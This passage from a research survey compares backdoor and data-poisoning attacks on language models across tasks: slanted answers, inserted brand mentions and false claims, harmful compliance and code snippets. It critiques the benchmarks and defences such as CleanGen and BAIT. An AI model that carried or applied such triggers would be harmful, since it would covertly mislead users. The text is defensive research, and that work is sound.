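With the step-by-step style, the success rate for the same model and trigger rose from almost zero to 94%. BadChain's extra reasoning step had a similarly large effect, and both cases show that the failure of one version of an attack is weak evidence that the next will fail. On the other three models (Mistral, Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model), the usual objective already gave success rates between 58% and 93% for these styles.

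The last column comes from a separate test of a detection method, for which the researchers retrained each model ten times, apparently with the extended objective. For the informal style, the average was 49%, compared with 90.5% in the main experiment, so some of the main figures seem to have come from lucky runs.

Testing this attack requires no judge model, since a tester can search the output for the attacker's sentence. The missing baseline doesn't matter, because an unattacked model would not invent the web address in that sentence. On ordinary inputs, these six backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 scored between 0.31 and 0.33 on METEOR, an overlap score that gives credit for synonyms, compared with 0.32 for the original. The researchers computed METEOR only for ordinary inputs, so it is unknown whether the model still answers the question properly when it adds the attacker's sentence. This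 matters because the attack depends on readers trusting the answer.

Wei and colleagues then had the same models reply to customer support tickets, a task that was not in the fine-tuning data. The Biblical-style backdoor succeeded at least 97% of the time on all four models and activated falsely on no more than 2.5% of ordinary tickets. Other styles were much less precise. The legal-style backdoor in Llama 3.1 activated on 73.5% of ordinary tickets, which a support team would soon notice. This may have happened because customers often write formally when they complain.

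In another version of BadStyle, the attacker hides instructions in the model's system prompt and trains nothing. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, this attack succeeded less often on ticket replies than on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. The success rate fell from 99.6% to 33.5% for Phi-4, from 98.6% to 85.0% for GPT-3.5, and from 100% to 90.0% for GPT-4. The drop can't be attributed to free text alone, because the attacker wrote the hidden instructions for the ticket test without knowing the task.

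### Steering the tone of answers on a topic

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test of slanted answers. (Anudeep Das of the University of Waterloo is not the Das of the survey by Das, Amini and Wu.) The attacker in this study is the company or person who builds the model and shares it online, perhaps for ideological reasons. This attacker doesn't need to hide the poisoned data from a developer, so the study covers poisoning rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100% of the fine-tuning data.

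The victim model in the main experiments was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 (2023). The attacker wanted it to give positive or negative answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. In three of the attacks, the topic alone is the trigger: VPI, ordinary fine-tuning on slanted answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the slanted answer to its original one. The other two, the Composite Backdoor Attack and EmbedX, also need particular words in the question.

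To score the answers, Das and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate their negativity from 0 to 10 and divided the result by 10. They tested utility with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They then applied two defences. CROW retrains the suspect model to make its internal processing more consistent, and CleanGen checks its output against a second model. For negative steering, the averages over all topics and poisoning rates were:

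| Attack | Negativity | Negativity after CROW | Negativity after CleanGen | MMLU | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | – | – | 0.46 | – |
| VPI | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

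All five attacks made the answers more negative on average than those of the unattacked model, whose score the study also reports. Because the scores are averages, a score of 0.37 could come from a minority of very hostile answers or from mild hostility in most of them.

The table only weakly supports Das and colleagues' conclusion that topic triggers are generally better than word triggers at inducing negative answers. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses a topic trigger, did no better than the two attacks with word triggers. VPI did much better, but GPT-4 wrote its training answers, while the other attacks used answers from Llama 2. The researchers think this explains VPI's lead. DPO is the remaining attack with a topic trigger, and some of its highest scores came from broken models. Its highest, 0.61 for Joe Biden at a poisoning rate of 5%, came from a model that scored 0.21 on MMLU, below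 the 0.25 expected from random guessing among four options.

With ordinary fine-tuning, poisoning rates between 5% and 50% gave negativity scores of 0.11 to 0.17, barely different from those of the unattacked model. At 100%, the scores rose to 0.24 for abortion, 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI. At that rate the training data contain no ordinary examples, so the model may simply have learned to be negative about everything. Das and colleagues report no negativity scores for other subjects, and a multiple-choice test can't reveal a change of tone, so it is uncertain whether these models have a backdoor in the usual sense.

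Positive steering seemed to fail, with a best score of 0.10, only 0.03 below the unattacked model's. Yan and colleagues had already found positive steering harder with VPI and suggested that this was because chat models are already positive. Das and colleagues add that the original model gave the positive training answers a lower probability than the negative ones, with perplexities of 6.1 to 7.5 compared with 5.4 to 6.0, so training had to change the model more.

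The judge's instructions may be a simpler reason. They define 0 as the absence of negativity, so the scale can't measure how positive an answer is. A neutral answer and an advertisement could both score 0, and a successful positive backdoor might have looked like a failure.

The judge is also given the model's answer without the question, and is told to assess negativity in general instead of hostility to the topic. It might score a passionate defence of abortion rights as negative because the defence attacks the other side. Das and colleagues did not compare the judge with human readers, which they list as future work. They also did not measure whether the slanted answers were accurate, relevant or well written. The MMLU results show only that most of the backdoored models kept their general knowledge.

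Another variation put the normal answer first in each poisoned example and the slanted one after it. This raised VPI's average negativity from 0.37 to 0.48 but weakened the Composite Backdoor Attack. It also made some VPI backdoors more resistant to the CROW defence. For Joe Biden at a poisoning rate of 100%, negativity was 0.45 before CROW and 0.67 after it.

CROW also lowered the average MMLU score for all five attacks. The comparison value of 0.46 seems to belong to the unattacked model before CROW, so the defence might similarly lower the score of a model with no backdoor. CleanGen returned negativity almost to normal and left MMLU between 0.44 and 0.48. However, CleanGen's second model was the original Llama 2, the clean version of the attacked model, which a customer may not have.

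### Recommending a brand

*AutoBackdoor* covers both slanted recommendations and false claims, so it offers a direct comparison. Its designers mixed 1,000 ordinary instructions with 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned ones and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the first task, a question containing the words "fast food" was supposed to make the model recommend McDonald's. In the second, a question about AI companies was supposed to make it describe McDonald's as one. The attack success rates were:

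| Victim model and aim | 10 poisoned examples | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, recommendation | 60.7% | 66.1% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1, false claim | 25.5% | 90.2% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| Mistral, recommendation | 46.3% | 74.1% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Mistral, false claim | 60.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, recommendation | 30.8% | 62.8% | 82.5% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5, false claim | 13.1% | 23.3% | 43.7% | 63.1% |

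The recommendation figures need a baseline, because a model asked about fast food may well mention McDonald's anyway. In an appendix, an unattacked Llama 3.1 named the brand in 33% of its answers. Ten poisoned examples raised this by about 27 points, to 61%. Qwen2.5's 31% may reflect no effect at all, but the appendix has no baseline for that model. The effect is clear with 200 examples. Across five pairs of topics and brands, the poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 named the target brand in 92 to 97% of their answers, compared with 26 to 36% for the unattacked model.

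The test in *AutoBackdoor* also measured how often the brand appeared, not whether the answer recommended it. It first searched for the brand's name, and a GPT model then checked doubtful outputs to see whether the name appeared in a natural and meaningful context. An answer that listed McDonald's among six restaurants could pass. Das and colleagues' judge, by contrast, was meant to measure the attitude of the whole answer. *AutoBackdoor* reports no comparison of its judge with human readers either.

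The designers also uploaded poisoned data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service to test two models from 2024. GPT-4o mini named the brand 98% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples, and the larger GPT-4o named it 99.9% of the time after training on 200. The service accepted the data, so the attack doesn't require access to a model's parameters.

### Writing a favourable review

The attack was much weaker when the output was a review of a whole scientific paper. *AutoBackdoor* tested this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 2,247 papers with their reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The trigger was a sentence in the paper, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend a "strong accept" whatever the paper's quality. This is the closest of these newer tests to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's slanted summaries, because the model has to read a long document and write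 about it.

The model was first trained to write reviews on clean data. At a poisoning rate of 10%, only 8% of its triggered reviews gave the verdict the attacker wanted. That share rose to 21% with 30% of the data poisoned, 32% with 40% and 56% with 50%. When the model learned reviewing and the backdoor together, the share stayed below 23% even with half the data poisoned. Further training on new clean reviews removed the backdoor completely.

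The designers suspect that the length of a paper weakens the trigger's effect. If so, a longer trigger should help, but a whole paragraph reached at most 51%, slightly less than the single sentence. Another possible explanation is that the model must base its verdict on a detailed review, which may give it many chances to return to an honest assessment. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

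*AutoBackdoor* also lacks a needed control, since it gives no "strong accept" rate for an unattacked model. The trigger sentence praises the importance of the paper under review, which might make even that model more generous. *AutoBackdoor* measures clean performance by how often the model's reviews agreed with GPT-4o's. Agreement was between 65% and 85% for the models that had learned reviewing first, but agreement with GPT-4o doesn't establish that the reviews were good.

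### Making a model state falsehoods

*AutoBackdoor* reports sharply different results across models for the false claim about McDonald's. With 50 poisoned examples, Mistral produced the claim in every case, Llama 3.1 in 90% of cases and Qwen2.5 in only 23%. The falsehood was much harder to teach to Qwen2.5 than the recommendation, but for Mistral it was at least as easy at every poisoning level, so false content is not always harder to instil.

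The choice of trigger may explain part of Qwen2.5's resistance. When the designers put a rare word at the start of the question instead, 200 examples raised its rate from 63% to 90%. "AI company" is an ordinary phrase with many true associations, which compete with the false one. Xu and colleagues saw similar competition in translation, where correct examples of the word "immigrant" made their attack harder.

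The paper doesn't report how often an unattacked model mentions McDonald's in this task. That matters less than it did for fast food, because a normal model rarely mentions McDonald's when asked about leading AI companies. But it could, for example as a business that uses AI to take orders, and a search for the name alone would count that as a successful attack.

*AutoBackdoor* treats its clean scores as a sign that the false answers are fluent and suit the question. But those scores, mostly between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10, are GPT-4's grades for answers to ordinary questions without the trigger, so they don't measure the quality of the false answers. The paper's examples do read smoothly, but the designers chose them, so they don't show how fluent the false answers usually are. The paper also gives no grades for the unattacked models, so readers can't tell whether the backdoor lowered the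 clean scores.

The claim is a limited test of misinformation. It is so absurd that any reader would notice it, and because it attaches the same name to every answer, it is more like a fixed output than a plausible lie that changes with the question. The paper also reports success rates of 98 to 99% for medical misinformation, financial fraud and political bias, each with 200 poisoned examples. These attacks would be more worrying, but the paper gives only the rates, without unattacked baselines or a clear account of what counted as a success. It includes no doctor's assessment of whether the poisoned medical answers are wrong, how wrong they are, or whether the rest of each answer is sound enough for a patient to believe.

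## Benchmarks that run several attacks on several tasks

Most results on backdoors in free text come from teams that each tested their own attack and chose their own models and definition of success. If one attack does better on film reviews than another does on summaries, the task is only one possible reason for the difference. A shared benchmark can rule out many of the other reasons, because one team runs the same attack on the same model with the same number of poisoned examples and changes only the task.

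Scoring is the hardest thing to keep the same across tasks. A tester can nearly do so by giving the attacker the same target in every task, such as one sentence that must appear in the output, and by running an unattacked model on the same inputs, with the trigger included.

Two large benchmarks, both published at conferences in 2025, compare attacks across tasks. Neither includes translation or uses the same target throughout. Nearly all their models date from before 2025, so the percentages describe older models rather than current ones. The benchmarks still show how the same attack performs on different tasks.

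### Five attacks with four aims

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, reports more than 200 experiments with eight attacks from four families. Five attacks poison the fine-tuning data, one (BadEdit) edits the model's parameters directly, one (TA²) shifts the model's internal activity while it generates text, and one (BadChain) corrupts the reasoning in the prompt. The benchmark mostly tests different families on different tasks, so the five data-poisoning attacks provide the best comparison across tasks.

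Li and colleagues trained these five with LoRA, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. The attacks differ in their triggers. BadNets uses an invented word, VPI a phrase naming a topic, and Sleeper a mention of the year. MTBA picks one of these three at random for each input, and the Composite Backdoor Attack scatters all three through it. The attacker wanted a wrong sentiment label on SST-2, a slanted answer, a set refusal message, or compliance with a harmful request. These are the average attack success rates (ASR) over four models (Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion and Mistral with 7 billion), calculated from the individual results:

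| Attack | Wrong label | Slanted answer | Set refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 79% | 92% | 89% |
| VPI | 97% | 52% | 94% | 87% |
| Sleeper | 96% | 10% | 63% | 86% |
| MTBA | 96% | 19% | 92% | 85% |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | 99% | 81% | 85% | 88% |
| Average of the five | 98% | 48% | 85% | 87% |
| Unattacked model, same triggers | 54% | 2% | under 1% | 39% |

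The five attacks perform almost identically on classification, but their average success rates at slanting answers range from 10% to 81%. A test on film reviews would not have shown that Sleeper and MTBA mostly fail at this. Results also differ widely between models, with VPI slanting 14% of answers from the smaller Llama 2 and 82% from the larger one.

The last row matters because the unattacked models already gave the "wrong" label to 54% of triggered reviews. A rate so close to half suggests that the test included reviews whose correct label was the target. If $b$ is the unattacked model's rate, the attack's share of the remaining room is

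$$g=\frac{\text{ASR}-b}{1-b}$$

This assumes that the attack doesn't undo any of the baseline successes. With the averages in the table, $g$ is 95% for wrong labels, 85% for refusals, 78% for harmful compliance and 47% for slanted answers. Classification is still the easiest target. Fixed refusals and slanted answers are both free text, but $g$ for refusals is much closer to $g$ for wrong labels than to $g$ for slanted answers. This fits the earlier evidence that a model learns one fixed output more easily than an output that depends on the question.

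Li and colleagues suggest that Sleeper did badly on slanted answers because a number has too little distinctive meaning for a large model to associate with the backdoor. But the same trigger worked on the same models for labels and harmful requests, so this can't be the whole explanation. MTBA's rate may be low simply because it splits the poisoned examples among three triggers, leaving fewer for each.

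The comparison isn't fully controlled. For harmful compliance, Li and colleagues trained one model on 400 triggered requests and 400 ordinary ones, a poisoning rate of 50%, while the slanting and refusal experiments used 500 general instructions. The number of poisoned examples may not matter much, since raising it from 100 to 400 in a separate test increased BadNets' rate of harmful compliance only from 83% to 88%.

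Mistral's results show why the baseline matters. The five attacks made it comply with 89% of triggered harmful requests on average, but the original model had already complied with 83%. Without the trigger, the backdoored versions complied with only 58%, probably because their training also included refusals. The trigger therefore raised compliance by 31 points in the backdoored models, but only to 6 points above the original model's rate.

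### Editing parameters and steering internal activity

With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, BadEdit worked well on classification but not on generation. Without demonstrations in the prompt, the model gave the target label to 89% of film reviews with the trigger and 51% without it. On the generation task, the attack's success rate was 41% with the trigger and 45% without it. On GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, BadEdit's success rate exceeded 90% on both kinds of task, so its failure to carry over from classification to generation depended on the model.

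It is unclear what that generation task was, because the results table and the appendix describe very different tests. The table lists it as sentiment steering, but the appendix describes a fact-checking dataset for which the attacker's target is a single fixed word.

TA² offers an unusually close comparison between choosing and writing, because the model and the attacker's aim stayed the same. The model either chose between an undesirable response and a clean one or wrote its own. On harmful requests, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose the undesirable response 98% of the time under attack and 25% without it. When it wrote the response, the attack had no such effect (25% compared with 28%). Llama 3 showed a similar pattern.

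With toxic statements, however, writing was sometimes easier to attack than choosing between two options. On Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama, TA² raised the toxicity rate by 54 points when the model wrote and by 14 when it chose. Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the attack separately for each model and version. TA² needs no trigger in the user's text, so it is a borderline case of a backdoor attack.

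### Repeating BadChain

The second benchmark, *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 models in more than 1,300 experiments. Both benchmarks repeated BadChain with a meaningless string as the trigger. The next table compares the resulting attack success rates with those that Xiang and colleagues reported for standard chain-of-thought prompting.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, ELBA-Bench | Llama 2 70B, original | Llama 2 70B, BackdoorLLM |
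|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.2% | 79.4% | 65.7% | 94.7% |
| MATH | 57.8% | 17.0% | 82.4% | 45.4% |
| ASDiv | 84.6% | 55.5% | 83.7% | 33.1% |
| CSQA | 78.3% | 12.3% | 66.4% | 12.9% |
| StrategyQA | 94.3% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 57.3% |
| Letter | 89.9% | – | 40.0% | 8.8% |

On five of the six datasets, Li and colleagues' success rates are between 31 and 54 points lower than the original ones, although they describe the drop as slight. They suggest that compressing the 70-billion-parameter model to fit in memory may be responsible.

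On GSM8K, the apparent exception, the attack ruined the models' ordinary performance. Llama 2 solved 50% of the problems without an attack, but only 0.8% when the prompt contained the altered demonstrations and the question had no trigger. In ELBA-Bench, GPT-3.5 fell from 57% to 5%. A model that gets nearly every ordinary question wrong doesn't have a backdoor in the usual sense, however often it follows the attacker's step.

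Both teams altered every demonstration for GSM8K, and Liu, Liang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on the lack of clean examples. Li and colleagues write that they altered more demonstrations for this dataset than the original study did, which may also explain their higher success rate.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable to BadChain. The trend is clear on GSM8K, where clean accuracy collapsed for every model, but much less clear on the other datasets. On StrategyQA, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 77% for the middle one and 57% for the largest. The Llama 3 results fit the claim better, since the larger of the two models had a higher ASR on five of the six datasets.

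Some of the ELBA-Bench results on reasoning are hard to believe. GPT-4o answered only 48% of the CSQA questions correctly without an attack, fewer than any of the three Vicuna models, and 74% with the altered demonstrations. An attack is unlikely to raise accuracy by 26 points, so the ordinary prompt or the answer extraction may have been faulty. Liu, Liang and colleagues also ran no attack other than BadChain on the reasoning datasets, yet they call it superior to the alternatives on reasoning.

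### Fine-tuning against prompt-only attacks on classification

ELBA-Bench includes seven attacks that use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA, and five that add text to the prompt without changing the model. According to Liu, Liang and colleagues, the fine-tuning attacks consistently do better than the prompt attacks on classification.

The size of the advantage depends on the dataset. The averages below cover five open models and all the attacks of each kind that the team ran on the four datasets:

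| Dataset | Labels | Expected ASR with no backdoor | Fine-tuning attacks, average ASR | Prompt-only attacks, average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 2 | 50% | 78% | 59% |
| SMS, spam detection | 2 | 50% | 92% | 71% |
| AG News, topics | 4 | 25% | 89% | 45% |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia entries | 14 | 7% | 79% | 36% |

The middle column is inferred from the test set sizes. For example, ELBA-Bench used 400 SST-2 reviews to measure ASR but 200 to measure false activations, and on DBpedia it used 1,400 and 1,300 entries. The differences match the share of inputs that already have the target label, so the ASR tests seem to include those inputs. An accurate model with no backdoor would then have an ASR of 50% on SST-2 and 7% on DBpedia.

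With the smaller Llama 2, BadNets scored 52% on SST-2, 27% on AG News and 8% on DBpedia. All three figures are about what a model with no backdoor would score, so the higher score on SST-2 doesn't mean the attack worked better there.

Fine-tuning attackers have an advantage because they give the model far more to learn from. ELBA-Bench used 400 to 1,400 training examples from each of these datasets and poisoned 10% of them, so the model saw 40 to 140 poisoned examples, five times each. For BadChain, which ELBA-Bench adapted to classification, the prompt contained six demonstrations, three of them altered. Six demonstrations can't cover all 14 DBpedia labels, which may be why the gap is wide on that dataset.

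Fine-tuning attacks didn't always beat prompt-only attacks, so "consistently" is too strong. On SST-2 with the smaller Llama 2, the two groups were about level, at 75% for fine-tuning and 76% for prompt-only attacks. The best prompt-only attack, which hides an instruction in the prompt, averaged 82% over the four datasets and five models, while BadNets, a fine-tuning attack, averaged 53%. Liu, Liang and colleagues didn't run the fine-tuning attacks on reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show whether those attacks keep their advantage there.

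### From labels to harmful answers and code

ELBA-Bench ran six of the fine-tuning attacks on both classification and generation with seven open models. The classifiers labelled tweets as hateful or normal, or by emotion. In the generation tasks, the attacker wanted the model to answer harmful requests or to insert a chosen snippet into Python code. The averages over the seven models are:

| Attack | Hate speech | Emotion | Harmful requests | Code |
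|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86% | 66% | 68% | 39% |
| GBTL | 96% | 96% | 35% | 45% |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | 95% | 88% | 47% | 76% |
| UBA | 97% | 99% | 79% | 69% |
| TPLLM | 91% | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| VPI | 100% | 99% | 52% | 82% |
| **Average** | **94%** | **89%** | **60%** | **63%** |

The averages are about 30 points lower on generation, even though the poisoning rate was higher (20% instead of 10%).

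GBTL searches for the single word that works best as a trigger. Liu, Liang and colleagues ran this search on SST-2 and reused the word for every task. It worked almost perfectly on other classification tasks but less than half the time on generation. They conclude that longer triggers suit generation better, and two attacks with phrase triggers, UBA and TPLLM, did have the highest success rates on harmful requests. However, UBA was designed to make models comply with harmful requests, so its result may have little to do with trigger length.

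VPI's high score on code isn't good evidence of a backdoor. Its usual trigger, a phrase about a politician, didn't work on either generation task, so ELBA-Bench replaced it. The new trigger for code was an explicit instruction to insert the attacker's snippet. An unattacked model that follows instructions might well obey it, and ELBA-Bench doesn't report how often one would.

Some of the classification results are also less impressive than they look. On the smaller Llama 2, the Composite Backdoor Attack succeeded on every triggered tweet in the hate-speech test. But it also activated on 99% of inputs with an incorrect version of the trigger, which is a failure if the attacker wants a precise trigger.

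The scoring also differed between tasks. For harmful requests, a GPT model judged the answers and rejected those that promised to help but contained nothing substantial. If the trigger made a model start complying but the model then wrote nothing useful, the attack would count as a failure even though it had changed the model's behaviour.

Question answering showed the opposite pattern. Liu, Liang and colleagues ran four prompt-only attacks on 100 factual questions from each of three datasets. With the smaller Llama 2, the attack from *DecodingTrust* succeeded 87 to 89% of the time, compared with 10% on DBpedia and 27% on AG News. ICLAttack, which also alters demonstrations, succeeded 67 to 72% of the time, compared with 11% and 23% on those two classification tasks. For these attacks and this model, short free-text answers were much easier to control than labels from a longer list. But the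 question-answering system also looked up documents, and the team prepared different prompts for it, so the tasks differed in more than the form of the answer.

PoisonedRAG reached at least 90% in all 27 combinations of dataset and model. Unlike the other three, it influences the answer by planting false documents in the collection that the system consults. The 27 combinations may overstate the evidence, because the published results for the 13- and 33-billion-parameter Vicuna models are identical for every attack and dataset, probably because of a copying error.

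### Which attacks met which tasks

The table below shows the combined coverage of both benchmarks. "Short answers" means factual questions with brief answers, and the other generation column covers harmful requests, slanted answers, refusals, code and similar tasks.

| Attack | Classification | Translation | Open-ended generation | Short answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, VPI, Composite Backdoor Attack | both | not run | both | not run | not run |
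| Sleeper, MTBA, BadEdit | BackdoorLLM | not run | BackdoorLLM | not run | not run |
| GBTL, UBA, TPLLM | ELBA-Bench | not run | ELBA-Bench | not run | not run |
| ITBA (poisoned instructions) | ELBA-Bench | not run | not run | not run | not run |
| TA² | not run | not run | BackdoorLLM | not run | not run |
| DecodingTrust attack, ICLAttack, hidden instruction | ELBA-Bench | not run | not run | ELBA-Bench | not run |
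| PoisonedRAG | not run | not run | not run | ELBA-Bench | not run |
| BadChain | ELBA-Bench | not run | not run | not run | both |
| BadPrompt, ProAttack, LLMBkd | not run | not run | not run | not run | not run |

Neither benchmark ran BadPrompt, ProAttack or LLMBkd on any task, so their results don't show how these three attacks would perform outside classification. *BackdoorLLM* cites BadPrompt, but only as an example of earlier work on text classification.

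BadChain is the only attack with results on both classification and reasoning, and it was not especially successful on classification, supposedly the simpler task. With the smaller Llama 2, its attack success rate (ASR) on classification was 70% for SST-2 and 19% for DBpedia. On reasoning, it was 83% for GSM8K and 95% for StrategyQA, but only 1% for ASDiv, which, like GSM8K, consists of school arithmetic problems. The ASR therefore varied more between datasets of the same task type than between the two types.

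### Why rates in different columns are hard to compare

The attacker's target usually changes with the task. In classification the attacker wants one label, in BadChain a number derived from the right answer, and in a jailbreak whatever the safety training forbids. A drop in attack success from 94% to 60% between tasks could mean that free text is harder to attack, that safety training makes the attack less effective, or that the judge is stricter. The models also change between tests. ELBA-Bench ran its reasoning tests partly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but its fine-tuning tests only on open models.

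Newer work covers more behaviours but doesn't solve this problem. *ICLShield* (2025), a study of defences, ran ICLAttack on classification and generation but used BadChain for reasoning. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) applies one attack method to three tasks, but changes both the trigger and the target for each. The trigger is a change in the option labels for multiple-choice questions, text about AI for sentiment, and a sensitive health topic for open-ended answers.

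*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses more recent models, including Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3. Its backdoors range from wrong sentiment labels to biased answers and unsafe advice. The researchers avoided using the same combination of trigger and attack method for different behaviours, so that a feature common to several backdoors would be unlikely to come from how they were made. This suits a search for common signs of a backdoor, but a comparison of tasks needs the same trigger and attack method for each task.

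*BackdoorAgent* (2026) extends the comparison to agents, running several attacks, including BadChain, on four tasks. An attack succeeds if the agent gives a wrong answer when answering questions, performs a destructive operation such as deleting a database when coding, makes a wrong purchase when using the web, or makes an unsafe manoeuvre when driving. The web task requires models that can process images, so the models tested also differ between tasks.

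*Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) tests three attacks on multi-turn conversations but doesn't rank them against each other, because each attack's success rate counts a different event. It uses the rates to check how well each attack still works when the language, trigger wording or domain changes. It also leaves out classification and ordinary question answering, because two of the attacks work over several turns after the trigger and those tasks end after a single answer.

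## Whether defences built for classifiers work on generated text

Testing mostly on classifiers has limited what is known about defences as well as attacks. Many defences for a film-review classifier rely on its label. They check how confident the model is in the label, how easily it changes, or which added words would force it. A translation or a summary has no such label. Researchers have since built defences for free text, which do well in the researchers' own tests, but those tests mostly involve backdoors that produce one fixed sentence or whose purpose the defender already knows.

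### Defences that depend on labels

STRIP is a defence that checks inputs while the model is in use. According to the description in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), the defender makes several copies of an input, alters each one differently, and measures how much the model's predictions vary. The trigger should outweigh the other words, so a triggered input should keep getting the same label. A simplified version of the measure is the entropy

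$$H=-\sum_k q_k\log_2 q_k$$

where $q_k$ is the share of the copies that receive label $k$. Suppose a tester alters an ordinary review in ten ways and the classifier labels six copies positive and four negative. The entropy is 0.97. If all ten copies of a triggered review come back positive, the entropy is 0, and the defender rejects the review.

When a model writes summaries, ten altered copies of an ordinary article give ten differently worded outputs, so the entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten outputs. If a backdoor makes the model write one fixed sentence, all ten outputs match and STRIP's approach still works. If the backdoor slants the summary or changes one word in it, the ten outputs differ just as they would without a trigger. STRIP relies on the attacker's output staying the same when the rest of the input changes, and these backdoors don't meet that condition.

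RAP, a related defence, adds a specially chosen word to the input. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) explains that this word sharply lowers the model's confidence in its output for a clean input but not for a triggered one. This drop is easy to check for one label, but a long answer contains hundreds of word choices, and the added word may legitimately change many of them.

ONION can miss style and grammar triggers, whether the victim model is a classifier or a translator. It deletes each word of the input in turn and uses a small language model, GPT-2, to measure how far the perplexity falls. A large fall suggests that the word didn't belong. ONION doesn't use the victim model's output, so in principle it works the same way for both kinds of model.

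Other defences inspect the model before anyone uses it. The main approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, describe it as a search for a text $\tau$ that forces a chosen label $y_t$ on inputs with other labels. In the notation used for attack success rate, the defender looks for

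$$\min_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{|T'|}\sum_{x\in T'}-\log p(y_t\mid x\oplus\tau)$$

If some short text makes the sum very small, the model probably has a backdoor. The defender doesn't know the attacker's label, so he repeats the search for each possible label. That takes two searches for film reviews and 14 for a classifier with 14 labels. Free text has too many possible outputs to search one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are about $10^{45}$ possible sequences of ten tokens.

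### Comparing the model with a second one

CleanGen works on the output as the model writes it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, start from the observation that a triggered model gives the attacker's words a much higher probability than another model would. For each token $x_t$ they compute

$$s_t=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{P^{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

where $P$ comes from the suspect model and $P^{\text{ref}}$ from a second, possibly weaker, reference model. If the ratio reaches 20, CleanGen discards the token and uses the reference model's choice. A token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 has a ratio of 3 and stays. One with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 has a ratio of 90 and goes.

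This requires no list of targets, and Li and colleagues tested it on quite varied targets. Their victim models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, so the figures are dated. MT-Bench is a set of questions whose answers are graded out of 10 by a GPT model.

| Attacker's aim | ASR, no defence | ASR, CleanGen | MT-Bench, no defence | MT-Bench, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 |
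| A snippet inserted into code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 |
| Mentions of a brand | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 |
| Harmful answers, several turns | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 |
| Harmful answers, one turn | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 |

Li and colleagues also tried general defences that researchers had used on classifiers. Fine-tuning on clean data left the multi-turn attack with a 76% success rate. Removing part of the network and then fine-tuning brought every attack down to 12% or less, but it made the answers noticeably worse, lowering MT-Bench scores by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Similar damage to a classifier might reduce its accuracy only a little.

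CleanGen took 1.3 times as long per token on average as generation without it, and it replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in answers to ordinary prompts. Its main drawback is that it needs a reference model that divides text into the same tokens as the suspect model and that the same attacker hasn't compromised. A reference model with a different attacker's backdoor still worked, with at most 5% of attacks succeeding. The tests don't cover the harder case of a model trained for a specialist field. CleanGen might replace that model's legitimate technical terms as if they were an attacker's phrase, because a general reference model might give them a low probability.

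### Detecting a fixed sentence

The near-automatic continuation that makes a fixed sentence easy for a model to learn also makes it easier for a defender to find.

BAIT, a method from the US detection programme TrojAI, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose the target output has four tokens. Without the trigger, a backdoored model might give the first token a probability of 0.00001, so it almost never writes the sentence. But if the defender supplies that token, the next three might have probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token, after a sample of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues with the same near-certain sequence each time. This means testing 32,000 starting tokens instead of $10^{45}$ sentences. Because the probability estimates are noisy, BAIT follows several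 likely continuations at each step.

Reese and colleagues tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors. BAIT's AUROC averaged 0.98, while five search methods that the team adapted for comparison averaged 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models dated from before 2025, and the targets were fixed texts such as a propaganda slogan or a harmful command. BAIT works by searching for the target text, so it has nothing to find if the attacker only wants a hostile tone.

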